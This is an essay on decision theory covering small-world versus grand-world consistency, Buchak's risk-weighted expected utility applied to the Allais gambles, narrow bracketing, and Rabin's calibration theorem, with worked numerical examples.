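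Kim calls a model weakly stable if the person's ranking stays the same under every refinement, and strongly stable if her probabilities and utilities do too. The traveller's bets for airport credit were only weakly stable, because a fuller account of what the credit would buy her changed the inferred probability of fog but not her ranking of the tickets. Carl's changes of mind are mostly changes in his probabilities and utilities, so they count more against strong stability than against weak stability.

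### Limiting the norm to small worlds

Binmore accepts the demand for consistency but limits where it applies. Savage's axioms require only that a person's decisions be consistent with each other, and he points out that consistency isn't always worth what must be given up for it. Physicists know that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap, yet they keep both because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain.

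On his account, consistency is useful when a person can use conflicts among her judgements to improve them. She imagines each course that events might take and asks what she would then believe. These beliefs will probably conflict, so she adjusts them until they are consistent, taking into account how much she trusts each one. Savage did something similar when he revised his answers to a puzzle about gambles after Maurice Allais pointed out that they were inconsistent. Once she has finished, she has allowed for everything she might learn. If she later reverses her view of which of two events is more likely, without having learned anything she hadn't planned for, she has made a mistake.

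If a decision maker's world is too large for her to work through every implication in advance, something may happen whose implications she never explored, and she would be foolish not to think again. Binmore sees nothing irrational in reversing a decision for this reason. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, make a similar distinction using two manufacturers. One wants to package twelve ounces of soup in as little tin as possible, and can prove with geometry that a design is the best. The other is designing a flight control system, which must work in conditions too complex and uncertain for such a proof.

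The restriction is reasonable but leaves most ordinary decisions outside the theory. Booking a flight is not a small world in Binmore's sense, because the traveller cannot work through everything she might learn before Tuesday. But she already knew when the hotel desk closed and didn't think of it, so it seems fair to call her ranking a mistake. That would seem much less fair if she had missed something nobody could have told her, such as the approach of a financial crisis that no one foresaw.

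*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) drops the demand that small decisions agree with the larger one. On Savage's approach, making a consideration explicit cannot change the choice, because the small world already takes it into account implicitly. The paper treats such changes as "a fact of life" and proposes that people enlarge their worlds over time and revise their choices. One objection is that such a person is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. She might commit to one act, though further thought would have recommended a second, and the two together were bound to lose money. The paper answers that no one would take the second act after committing to the first. This works as long as she remembers the first commitment when she considers the second, but people who make their decisions separately may not.

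### Letting the chooser close the description

Edward McClennen questioned the first step of the argument for agreement. In a passage from 1990 that Thoma and Weisberg quote, he accepts that possibilities may be endless but holds that evaluating risks "requires some sort of closure". Wherever a person stops considering further consequences, she has to treat the outcomes as final. They are "black boxes" whose contents make no difference to her evaluation. On this view, outcomes have their value at whatever level of description she chooses. If the traveller describes the flights only by their fares, a hotel bill cannot show that she ranked them wrongly.

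Thoma and Weisberg object that the details a person leaves out of one decision usually matter to her in others. Someone choosing between gambles may treat a million dollars as a final outcome, but in another decision she will care how much interest it earns or whether an illness will stop her from enjoying it. McClennen would have to say that what she ultimately values changes from one choice to the next. Thoma and Weisberg suspect that few decision theorists would accept this.

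The objection is strongest when both descriptions apply to the same choice. The traveller pays for the flight and the hotel from the same account in the same week, and she is annoyed with herself when the second bill arrives. If her choice only had to make sense within her horizon, she would have no reason to be annoyed. McClennen is right that everyone has to limit what they consider, but that doesn't make every limit equally good.

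Glenn Shafer questions whether the wider preference exists before anyone asks for it. In *Savage Revisited* (1986), he argues that Savage's case for his postulates relies on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted. People construct their probabilities and preferences, as well as the small worlds in which they make these judgements. Kim quotes Shafer's summary of three decades of research: "The preferences people express are unstable. They depend on the questions asked."

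Kim illustrates this with a study of college students and job offers. Job A paid $31,500 with 15 days' holiday, and Job B paid $36,500 with 5. When the students simply chose between them, 75 per cent took Job B. In another task, they saw Job A beside a job with 5 days' holiday and filled in the salary that would make the two equally attractive. Anyone who wrote more than $36,500 implied that Job B didn't pay enough to make up for the lost holiday. By this measure, only 25 per cent preferred Job B. Both tasks described the jobs by salary and holiday, so the students didn't change their answers because they had learned of a new feature. If they had a settled ranking of the two jobs, at least one of the tasks failed to reveal it.

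If people construct preferences in this way, a small-world ranking cannot misrepresent a grand-world ranking that they never constructed. Shafer can still criticise a bad frame, because he regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy. It compares the person's problem to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. A roulette player knows the chances and every possible payout. The traveller's table of fares and weather made her booking look like roulette, but it left out part of what she might have to pay.

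We can also criticise a frame by reference to the person's goal, without appealing to the grand world. Kim suggests that a goal determines which features of an outcome are relevant. If someone only wants to arrive at a meeting on time, it doesn't matter whether he arrives sweaty or missing a shoe. If the traveller's goal was to get to her meeting as cheaply as possible, her frame was too narrow by her own standard, because it left out the hotel, which affects the cost of the trip. She could ignore legroom, which doesn't affect the cost. This answer is attractive, but it makes inference harder, because one booking doesn't reveal a person's goal, and a ranking that is right for a cheap trip may be wrong for a comfortable one.

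### Choosing with a model one distrusts

The traveller may suspect that she has left something out without knowing what. Modica builds a theory around this suspicion. He holds that isolated decisions don't quite reproduce the grand decision and are the proper thing to study, so he avoids Savage's problem of matching the two. In Savage's theory, an act that yields the same consequence in every state is as good as the consequence itself. Modica's chooser instead treats such an act as the consequence plus some variation that she can't perceive.

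In one version of the theory, she can also compare acts with lotteries run by an objective device such as an urn, which carry no hidden variation. Modica proves that, under his axioms, the value she gives an act is

*α* × (its expected utility in her model) + (1 − *α*) × *v*,

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far she trusts her model, and *v* reflects how optimistic she is about the unknown. Let *α* be 0.8 and *v* be 50. The evening flight, which scored 95 in the worked example, is now worth 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86. The afternoon flight falls from 97 to 87.6. She would give up either flight for a lottery with an expected utility of 90. Bad prospects improve, since an act that scores 20 in her model is worth 26.

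The afternoon flight still ranks above the evening flight, and always will, because the formula adjusts every act in the same way. An observer who saw her choose only among flights could not tell that she distrusted her model. Her distrust also doesn't help her choose between them. How good the evening flight is depends much more on things she has left out, such as when the hotel desk closes, but a single measure of trust cannot reflect that difference. The theory plausibly explains why someone might pay for a guarantee, but she can't use it to work out which of her rankings to worry about.

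### Weaker requirements

Replacing expected utility with another kind of theory does not remove the difficulty. Supporters of Conviction Narrative Theory, which holds that people facing deep uncertainty decide with the help of stories, faulted probabilistic theories for failing on grand-world problems but praised their own theory for how it handles small-world problems. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, calls this a double standard. A story can omit a relevant detail as easily as a decision table can, and so can a rule of thumb or a list of pros and cons. The need to simplify is therefore no reason to prefer one theory of choice to another.

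Theories differ in how they respond when the frame is redrawn. One rule, which goes back to Laplace, gives every listed state equal weight when the chooser has no idea which is more likely. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) points out that splitting a state in two can change the rule's advice. The traveller, for example, is choosing between three units of credit in fog, worth 2 each, and five units in clear weather, worth 1 each. If she lists "fog" and "clear", the options score 3 and 2.5, so she should take the first. If she lists "fog", "clear and windy" and "clear and still", they score 2 and about 3.3, so she should take the second. Yet she has learned nothing about the weather, and the wind doesn't affect what she wins. One can detect this failure without knowing what the grand world contains, so a modest version of small-world consistency could require that splitting a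 state in an irrelevant way never changes a ranking.

Sometimes a person can also work out how far a whole class of refinements could move a score. Suppose the traveller's evidence supports clear weather to the extent of 85 per cent and fog to the extent of 10 per cent, and leaves the other 5 per cent undecided between them. A common rule splits the undecided part equally. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* cites a proof by Wilson that, over all the ways of refining the states, the scores from this rule range between the score with the whole undecided part assigned to the worst case and the score with all of it assigned to the best. For the evening flight these limits are 85 and 90. The afternoon flight scores 97 regardless, so no such refinement can put the evening flight ahead. The result covers only finer divisions of the states she has listed, with the outcomes valued as before,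 so she could not have learned about the hotel from it.

For that she needs to compare her problem with a somewhat larger one. In *The Bounded Bayesian*, Laskey (2013) asks what justifies using decision theory in a small world if the formal arguments for it assume coherence in the grand one. The paper is about machines with limited computing capacity, and Laskey proposes analysing how well a search through small models approximates a larger model that a person can still write down. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) look for conditions on beliefs and preferences that would make a person's limited picture adequate for a particular decision, even though she will become aware of more later.

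The traveller could check whether her ranking holds when she adds the next few details she can think of. If she goes only by price and the late hotel costs £20 more than her usual one, she still prefers the £90 evening flight, by a margin of £10. An £8 bag fee on that flight would cut the margin to £2, and a late taxi costing £15 more than the bus would reverse the ranking. Had she started with a margin of £300, she could reasonably have stopped after the hotel.

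This test can show that a frame is too narrow, which is difficult on McClennen's view, and it doesn't require a complete description of anything. But it cannot show that a frame is wide enough, because the next detail might still reverse the ranking. The result also depends on who chooses the details. The traveller will tend to think of costs she has faced before. A booking site that earns a commission on evening flights might suggest that she check the legroom and the meals, and her preference could stay the same after every check without anyone mentioning the hotel.

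## Attitudes to risk when each prize is itself a gamble

When the traveller gave the evening flight a utility of 100, she was averaging over trips on which her suitcase arrives and trips on which the airline loses it. The average was good enough because she was maximizing expected utility. Not everyone weighs risks as expected utility theory requires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the theory. For people who weigh risks differently, simplifying a problem can reverse a ranking even if they omit nothing and calculate every figure correctly.

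### Grouping outcomes

Expected utility theory is partition invariant because a group of outcomes adds the same amount to a gamble's expected utility whether we count the outcomes separately or multiply their average utility by the group's probability. The gamble's other outcomes don't affect this calculation.

Risk-weighted expected utility (REU), which the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, gives up this property. In her theory a person has a risk function *r* as well as utilities and probabilities. List the outcomes of a gamble from the worst, *u*₁, to the best, *u*ₙ, and let *P*ₖ be the probability of getting *u*ₖ or better. Then

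REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + … + *r*(*P*ₙ)(*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁).

The formula starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the chance of getting it. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) is less than *p*, possible improvements count for less and the person is cautious. Buchak's usual example is *r*(*p*) = *p*², which treats an even chance of an improvement as if it were one in four.

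Thoma and Weisberg apply this function to a gamble with equally likely outcomes of 0, 1 and 2. Its REU is (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9. If the lower two outcomes are grouped into a single prize, that prize is an even chance of 0 or 1, which has an REU of (1/2)² = 1/4. The grouped gamble then yields 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, so its REU is 1/4 + (1/3)² × (2 − 1/4) = 4/9. Redescribing the gamble this way lowers its value by a fifth, even though the final outcomes and their probabilities are the same.

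With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the REU of a gamble equals the average of the worse of two independent draws from it. Two draws from 0, 1 and 2 can come out in nine equally likely ways. The worse draw is 0 in five of them, 1 in three and 2 in one, so the REU is 5/9. If we draw twice from 0 and 1 alone, the worse draw is 1 in one case out of four, so the pair is worth 1/4. In the full gamble, the worse draw is 1 in three of the eight cases where it is either 0 or 1, because a 1 drawn alongside a 2 also counts, so the pair is worth 3/8 there.

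Buchak accepts that REU is not partition invariant. She holds that a person should apply the formula only to final outcomes, described so fully that their value doesn't depend on anything further. That makes REU a theory for the grand world.

### The Allais gambles

The main evidence for REU comes from a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. People choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

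| Gamble | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – | 1 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% | .9901 |
| C | 90% | – | 10% | .0200 |
| D | 89% | 11% | – | .0121 |

Many people choose A and C. No set of utilities for the three sums can make both choices maximize expected utility. Someone who moves from A to B gives up an 11 per cent chance of a million for a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Someone who moves from D to C makes the same exchange, so an expected-utility maximizer who accepts it in one case must accept it in the other.

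The last column of the table uses *r*(*p*) = *p*² and gives the three sums utilities of 0, 1 and 2. A then has a higher value than B, and C than D. Moving from A to B or from D to C adds a .1 chance of five million, which raises the value by (.1)² × 1 = .01. But moving from A to B also cuts the chance of winning at least a million from 1 to .99, which lowers the value by 1 − (.99)² = .0199. Moving from D to C cuts that chance from .11 to .10, which lowers the value by only .0021. The usual choices follow for any utility of five million between 1.21 and 2.99 times that of one million.

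### A million dollars as a gamble

These calculations treat a million dollars as a final outcome. But the winner might still fall ill, lose a lawsuit or meet the love of her life, so by Buchak's own rule the formula should apply to the lives that might follow. Thoma and Weisberg replace each sum with a normal distribution (a bell curve) of life outcomes, centred on the sum's original utility. They start with a standard deviation of .2, which makes a million dollars worth five standard deviations of ordinary luck. They consider this assumption favourable to REU.

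With *r*(*p*) = *p*², A now scores .887 and B .900, so the preference for the sure million reverses. C still scores higher than D (−.073 versus −.079). An REU maximizer who thinks about her whole life would therefore choose B and C, as would an expected utility maximizer with the same figures.

The worse-of-two-draws rule explains the reversal. Two draws from A are both lives with a million dollars, and the worse one averages .113 below the usual level for that prize. Two draws from B have different prizes about one time in five. When they do, the worse life is almost certainly the one with the smaller prize, and it averages the usual level for that prize. Luck therefore lowers the value of B only about four-fifths as much as it lowers the value of A, which is enough to put B ahead.

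Suppose someone calculates the REU of each sum separately and puts the results back into the formula. Nothing, a million and five million become −.113, .887 and 1.887. B then scores .877, less than the .887 for A, the sure million, so she prefers A again. Her preference for A depends on evaluating each sum separately first, which is the kind of grouping that REU forbids.

The result depends on how much luck is in the model and how cautious the person is. Thoma and Weisberg tried risk functions of the form *r*(*p*) = *p*ˣ, which are more cautious the higher the exponent *x*. A very high exponent restores the preference for A but also makes D better than C. The last column below gives the chance that a life with the million turns out no better than an average life without it:

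| Standard deviation | Exponents that give both A and C | Chance that the million leaves her no better off |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 2.05 to almost 2.9 | about 1 in 10²³ |
| .15 | some part of 2.2 to 2.7 | about 1 in 76 billion |
| .19 | some part of 2.5 to 2.6 | about 1 in 14 million |
| .20 | none found | about 1 in 3.5 million |

All these exponents imply extreme caution. With an exponent of just 2, someone who values every dollar equally would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. Thoma and Weisberg also object that the ranges are too narrow. Allais preferences are common, so a good explanation shouldn't require people to have almost exactly the same exponent.

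They then allowed for the security that money brings by giving larger sums smaller standard deviations. With .4, .2 and .1 for the three sums, B still wins, because the comparison between A and B depends almost entirely on how uncertain life with one million is, and that figure hasn't changed. Some combinations restore the usual choices, but only with exponents between 2.1 and 2.7 and very little uncertainty about life with either prize. Thoma and Weisberg add that people choose A because they are sure to walk away with a million dollars. A model based on long-term financial security would therefore produce the right answer for a different reason.

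None of this proves that every realistic version of REU fails, and they say other curves might do better. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the bell curve. Any luck that affects all three prizes equally, and is too small to make a poorer life better than a richer one, will lower A's value more than B's.

### Buchak's replies

In her first reply in *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) makes two changes to the model. She lowers the utility of five million from 2 to 1.3, on the grounds that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. She also makes the curves lopsided. A million dollars makes the worst lives much less likely, so its curve has a high peak with a long tail of worse outcomes. Without the money, life will probably be fine and might be great, so that curve has a long tail of better outcomes. With these changes, *r*(*p*) = *p*² again gives A and C for spreads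 up to about .17.

The lower utility is possible but needs defending. Buchak illustrates diminishing value with a logarithmic scale, on which five million is worth less than twice as much as one million to anyone who starts with less than about $340,000. But the ratio is about 1.5 for someone who starts with $50,000, and falls to 1.3 only for someone who starts with less than $5,000. Other scales could give a ratio of 1.3 for richer people.

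The lopsided curves help less than they seem to. The .17 is a scale setting that equals the standard deviation only for a symmetrical curve. Skewing the curve as much as Buchak does reduces the standard deviation to about .106, hardly more than the .1 that she agrees is implausibly small. The chance that a millionaire's life is no better than the average life without the money rises from 1 in 10²³ to about 1 in 3 million, but that is still very low given how many people suffer a serious illness or bereavement. The curves also make good luck strangely rare. The average life with five million is only .3 better than the average life with one million, yet the chance that someone with one million has a life that good is below 1 in 100 million. With a symmetrical curve that had the same average and standard deviation, the chance would be about 1 in 400. Buchak explains why money should protect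 people from disaster, but not why it should stop them from being unusually lucky.

Buchak's other reply is more persuasive. She argues that people who consider the Allais gambles set aside what might later happen to a millionaire and treat the money as a stand-in for something valuable in itself. Similarly, someone who hears a thought experiment about a runaway trolley isn't supposed to answer that she would jump onto the tracks herself. The grand world is the one the thought experiment stipulates, and in it A really is safe. Buchak points out that people typically defend choosing A by saying it risks nothing, and that the same pattern appears when the prizes are grades or health.

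The studies she cites support this account for some people. In a 1968 experiment by MacCrimmon, about 40 per cent of participants made the Allais choices, and 80 per cent judged the reasoning behind them more logical than the reasoning for expected utility. In a second version with less numerical descriptions, 50 per cent did. In Oliver's 2003 study of health outcomes, 14 of 38 people made the equivalent choices, and seven of those 14 explained both choices. Two gave reasons that suggest weighting by rank, as in REU. Another two seemed to treat the sure outcome as something they already had and could lose, which is how the philosopher James Joyce explains the pattern. The other three mixed the two kinds of reason. Seven people are too few to show which explanation is more common.

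Buchak concludes that REU captures a real form of reasoning, even if people misapply it when a prize of a million dollars is itself a gamble. This is a reasonable defence of REU as an account of what people find persuasive, but it doesn't support using their answers to predict or guide choices in ordinary life, where no prize is final. Thoma and Weisberg note that, by Buchak's own account, REU and expected utility recommend nearly the same choices in the grand world under plausible assumptions. They conclude that anyone who has to simplify would do better to maximize expected utility, whose recommendations still hold after the simplification. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, reaches a similar result for people who evaluate whole courses of action over time.

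### Which simplifications survive

The philosopher Rachael Briggs objects that REU maximizers lose a valuable tool for making decisions. An expected-utility maximizer can work out how good a flight is if there is fog and use that figure in any later calculation. An REU maximizer can't, because the value of that part may depend on what happens in the rest of the problem.

Briggs's example is a cup of frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a topping. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2015), uses it to show that some simplifications remain possible. Leaving out the possible additive in the topping, we can give the four outcomes these utilities:

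| | Topping | No topping |
|---|---|---|
| Cursed | −40 | −45 |
| Not cursed | 20 | 15 |

Every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one. Buchak calls such groups contiguous because no outcome outside a group ranks between two of its members. If we divide the outcomes into two contiguous groups, each group's contribution depends only on the probabilities and utilities inside it.

Suppose the four outcomes are equally likely and *r*(*p*) = *p*². Their weights, from worst to best, are then 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. The two cursed outcomes contribute −45 × 7/16 − 40 × 5/16, or about −32.2, and this doesn't change if the plain uncursed yogurt improves from 15 to 25. But if the buyer had grouped the outcomes by topping, the same improvement would have changed the contribution of the two outcomes with a topping from −11.25 to −8.75, although neither of them is any better. This is because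 the plain uncursed yogurt now ranks above the outcome worth 20, whose weight rises from 1/16 to 3/16.

Buchak considers this restriction sensible, since a buyer ought to think about the curse before the topping. She concedes that REU maximizers have a harder time simplifying, and that dividing a problem into more than two groups works only if the groups' probabilities stay fixed. The buyer must also know roughly how the detailed outcomes rank before she can tell whether a grouping is safe, and she may have been simplifying to avoid thinking about those outcomes.

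Grouping outcomes by the sum of money won may be safe but of little use. In Thoma and Weisberg's model, the curves for the three prizes barely overlap, so grouping lives by prize is almost contiguous. Yet a million dollars is worth .887 in gamble A and about .908 in gamble B, because its rank and probability differ between the two. Someone can calculate either value, but she can't use it in the other gamble.

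### When the observer misses a connection

An observer can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that someone has violated expected utility theory when she hasn't. Bordley and Hazen (1992), in *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, point out that Savage's axioms don't justify maximizing expected utility within a small world unless its gambles are statistically independent of those in other small worlds. If the gambles aren't independent, a person who obeys the axioms may behave inside the small world as if she followed one of several rival theories, including one that Allais proposed.

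Suppose a woman maximizes expected utility and assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2 to winning nothing, one million and five million dollars. Gamble A is cash. The other three are investments that pay nothing if the stock market crashes, and their stated odds already include the 1 per cent chance of a crash. She would also lose her job in a crash, which would lower her utility by 2 if she had won nothing but wouldn't matter if she had a million dollars to live on.

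| Gamble | Money alone | Job lost in the same crash | Job lost independently (1% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.01 | .99 | 1.0098 |
| C | .12 | .10 | .102 |
| D | .11 | .09 | .0922 |

In B, she gets nothing only in a crash, so she loses her job exactly when she has no winnings. That lowers B's expected utility by .01 × 2 = .02 and makes A the better choice. C and D each lose .02 as well, so C stays ahead of D. She chooses A and C, and an observer who knows only the sums and the odds will find no utilities that fit her choices. He might conclude that she is an REU maximizer with a strong dislike of risk. But if he offered her the same odds on a lottery drum, which has nothing to do with her job, she would choose B.

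An observer who ignores background risk can mistake someone who cares about risk for an expected-utility maximizer, as in Thoma and Weisberg's case, where the background luck was independent of the gamble. The observer can also make the opposite mistake when the background risk is tied to the gamble, as it is here.

She might also be mistaken about the connection. In *Correlation Misperception in Choice*, Ellis and Piccione model people who misjudge how the returns on their investments move together and then maximize expected utility given those beliefs. If the woman wrongly thought that she would lose her job in a crash, she would make the same choices. The observer would understand her preferences once he learned of this belief, but she might want him to correct it before acting on her behalf.

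Qiu and Ahn (2021), in *Uncertainty from the small to the large*, ask whether an observer can infer such a belief by watching two kinds of decision separately, without seeing a bet that depends on both. They find that he can, provided the prizes in one affect the value of the prizes in the other. They do in the example, because money is worth more to her if she has lost her job. If the values added up, no choice of this kind would reveal the connection, but she would also have no reason to take it into account.

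### What the chooser took the prizes to be

Suppose the traveller's assistant has to invest her savings. It asks her about the four Allais gambles to find out how cautious to be, and she chooses A and C. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) sets aside whether such preferences are rational, because anyone measuring real people's attitudes has to allow for them. But her two answers fit several descriptions of her, which makes it hard for the assistant to work out how cautious to be.

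She may be an REU maximizer who imagined the money as a final outcome. The assistant would then have learned how she reasons about idealized prizes, but it could predict her considered choice of investments only by modelling the rest of her life. She may instead have been thinking of a crash, or she may care about what she could have had. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) discusses people who prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. These choices violate expected utility if the prizes are just sums of money, but not if each prize also includes what the other option would have paid, because getting nothing after refusing a certain 3,000 is then a different outcome from getting nothing after refusing a 25 per cent chance of it. An investor like that might mind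 a loss much less if nobody told her how the alternatives had done.

Varying the questions can narrow the possibilities. *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023) reports that the Allais pattern can disappear when the prizes are small or when the experimenter adds the same large amount to all of them. The second finding is consistent with a dread of ending up with nothing, like that of the woman who feared for her job, but it is also consistent with REU. On a logarithmic scale, once an extra two million is guaranteed, a further five million is worth about 3.09 times as much as a further one million. An REU maximizer with *r*(*p*) = *p*² switches to B at a ratio of 2.99. The assistant would learn more by changing what decides the gamble. If she chose A when the stock market determined the result and B when a lottery drum did, it should ask what else she expects to happen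 in a crash.

Even that answer might have another explanation. Chew and Sagi (2008), in *Small worlds*, allow a person's attitude to risk to differ between sources of uncertainty. They define a small world as a self-contained collection of events that the person can compare with one another. Within each collection she acts as if she assigned ordinary probabilities to the events, but she may be more cautious about one collection than another. This could explain why many people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. They may think red equally likely from both urns but dislike risk more when they don't know the mixture. If the traveller is like this, her answers about a lottery drum may accurately describe her attitude to lotteries but be a poor guide to how much of her savings she would want in shares.

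## Choices made one at a time

How cautious a person seems also depends on how many risks she considers together. In his 1963 article *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson described offering some lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss. They would win $200 if they called it correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept if Samuelson promised to let him make a hundred such bets.

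The series looks attractive because it wins $5,000 on average, and he would lose money only if he won 33 or fewer of the hundred tosses, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,300. Samuelson nevertheless thought the answer irrational for anyone who maximizes expected utility. Suppose the colleague has played 99 tosses and may stop. He has said he doesn't want a single toss, and only one remains, so he should stop. A series of a hundred is therefore worse for him than a series of 99. By the same reasoning, 99 is worse than 98, and so on down to none. Samuelson advised dividing the risk instead of multiplying it. A hundred bets of $1 against $2 would also have made a loss very unlikely, and the colleague could have lost at most $100.

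Samuelson's proof assumes that the colleague would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth he might reach during the series, from $10,000 poorer to $20,000 richer. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series might be acceptable to someone who would take the single toss once he was richer. Suppose the colleague feels each dollar lost as strongly as four dollars gained, and measures both from the wealth he had at lunch. One toss is then worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 4 × 100 = −100 to him. Two tosses, which he also refused, are worth ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 4 × 200 = −50. Three are worth 37.5, and a hundred are worth almost the full 5,000. His choices are consistent, because after a few wins another toss can no longer put him below where he started. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) also disputes the impression that accepting such a series must conflict with expected utility.

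### What narrow bracketing is

A second colleague might feel losses just as strongly but treat each toss as if it were the only one, counting gains and losses afresh every time. If Samuelson offered him the hundred tosses one by one, he would refuse them all. Judging each toss separately is called narrow bracketing, and it is the only difference between the two men.

Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, distinguish broad from narrow bracketing for a person who makes two choices and cares only about their total. If she brackets broadly, the total she chooses depends only on which totals are possible, however the experimenter divides them between the two choices. If she brackets narrowly, she makes each choice as if the other added nothing, so changing the options in one doesn't affect what she picks in the other.

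A change of wording can alter a choice even when no other decision is involved, as it did in Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic question. Someone can consider her decisions together or separately, whether she thinks of the outcomes as gains or losses.

In practice, wording often affects which decisions people combine, as it did in Fallucchi and Kaufmann's experiment. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to decode sequences of letters. One group chose between decoding no sequences and 15, and on average wanted $2.31 extra to do the 15. A second group chose between 15 and 30, and wanted $2.88 for the additional work, presumably because they expected to be more tired by then. A third group faced the same totals as the second, but the page listed 15 sequences as compulsory and asked about "extra" ones. These workers wanted only $2.07 for their second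 batch, about what the first group had wanted for its first. The difference between $2.07 and $2.31 was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and workers who had allowed for the compulsory sequences would have wanted more than the first group, not less. Fallucchi and Kaufmann argue that the workers can't have been saving themselves mental effort, since combining the batches only required adding 15 to 15 and adding two small sums of money.

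### Rabin's calibration theorem

Expected utility theory explains caution about money by saying that each further dollar is worth less to a person than the one before. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this cannot sensibly explain why people refuse small bets. A short version of his argument starts with a woman who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor she was.

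1. Her refusal means that the next $110 would add no more to her utility than the last $100 she owns. Call the utility of that last $100 one unit. The next $110 is then worth at most one unit.
2. Suppose she were $110 richer. The last $100 she owned would then be part of that $110. Later dollars are never worth more than earlier ones, so this $100 would be worth at most 10/11 of a unit. She would still refuse the bet, so the following $110 would also be worth at most 10/11 of a unit.
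3. In the same way, the limit for each further $110 is 10/11 of the limit for the one before. The sum 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … never exceeds 11, so no fortune of any size could add more than 11 units.
4. Now suppose she loses money. The top $110 of her present wealth consists of the last $100, worth one unit, and ten earlier dollars that are worth at least as much each. Losing it costs her at least 1.1 units. She would refuse the bet at that level too, so the next $110 down is worth at least 1.21 units, and so on.
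5. After eight such steps she is $880 poorer and has lost at least 1.1 + 1.21 + … + 2.14 units, or about 12.6.

A loss of $880 would therefore hurt her more than any gain could please her, so she would refuse an even chance of losing $880 or winning a billion dollars. If she were $10,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less than 1/5,000 of what it is worth to her now. Plenty of people refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone has preferences this extreme.

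The theorem doesn't require the woman to refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, cite a version in which she refuses it whenever she has less than $300,000. She must then refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million whenever she has less than $290,000.

### Doubts about the premise

Rabin described his theorem as assuming nothing about utility except that it is concave, meaning that extra money matters less the more a person has. Gelman (2005) replies that the important assumption is that the person refuses the small bet over a wide range of wealth. In *What can we infer about someone who rejects a 50:50 bet*, Collins criticizes the common shortcut of drawing the absurd conclusion from a single refusal.

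One refusal proves very little. Suppose a woman has $50,000, which she needs for the deposit on a house, and each dollar below that sum is worth 1.2 times as much to her as each dollar above it. She refuses to risk $100 to win $110 on a coin flip, because losing $100 would matter as much to her as winning $120. But she would risk $1,000 to win $1,250, and if she had $51,000 she would take the small bet as well. An observer who applied Rabin's theorem to her one refusal would badly misjudge her.

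This defence can explain one person's refusal on one day. If she still refuses after she is paid, and again after a large bill, the point at which losses begin to hurt more must be moving with her wealth, which a fixed utility function for wealth doesn't allow. Refusals are also common among people with very different amounts of money. Mu and colleagues report a study by Barberis, Huang and Thaler of clients of an American bank whose median wealth was over $10 million. Of these clients, 71 per cent turned down a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or winning $550. Each client answered at only one level of wealth, so the study doesn't test Rabin's premise directly, but it is hard to believe that most of them happened to be just above some important threshold.

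*Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) reports another reply, by Cox and Sadiraj, that the paradox affects only theories that assign utility to a person's total wealth, and not expected utility of income. A person who assigns utility to what she wins or loses can refuse the small bet without caring so little about a billion dollars. But she does so by judging the bet apart from the rest of her money, which is close to bracketing narrowly.

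Giving up expected utility doesn't by itself solve the problem. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (2008) shows that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to a broad range of rival theories. Rabin and Richard Thaler favoured an explanation combining loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, with the habit of keeping separate mental accounts. Loss aversion can't explain the choice without separate accounts, because if a woman adds the bet to everything else that might happen to her finances this year, losing $100 will rarely decide whether she ends the year better or worse off than she began it.

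### Adding the bet to other risks

Mu and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem that covers nearly every theory of choice under risk. They give the example of an investor with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the American stock market. The standard deviation of her wealth is about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. When someone offers her a coin toss, she is choosing between her uncertain wealth with the bet and without it.

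One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of ending up with any given sum of money or more, and a better chance for some sums. Under almost every theory of choice, people should prefer the dominant gamble. Mu and colleagues prove that with enough background risk, accepting a favourable bet dominates refusing it.

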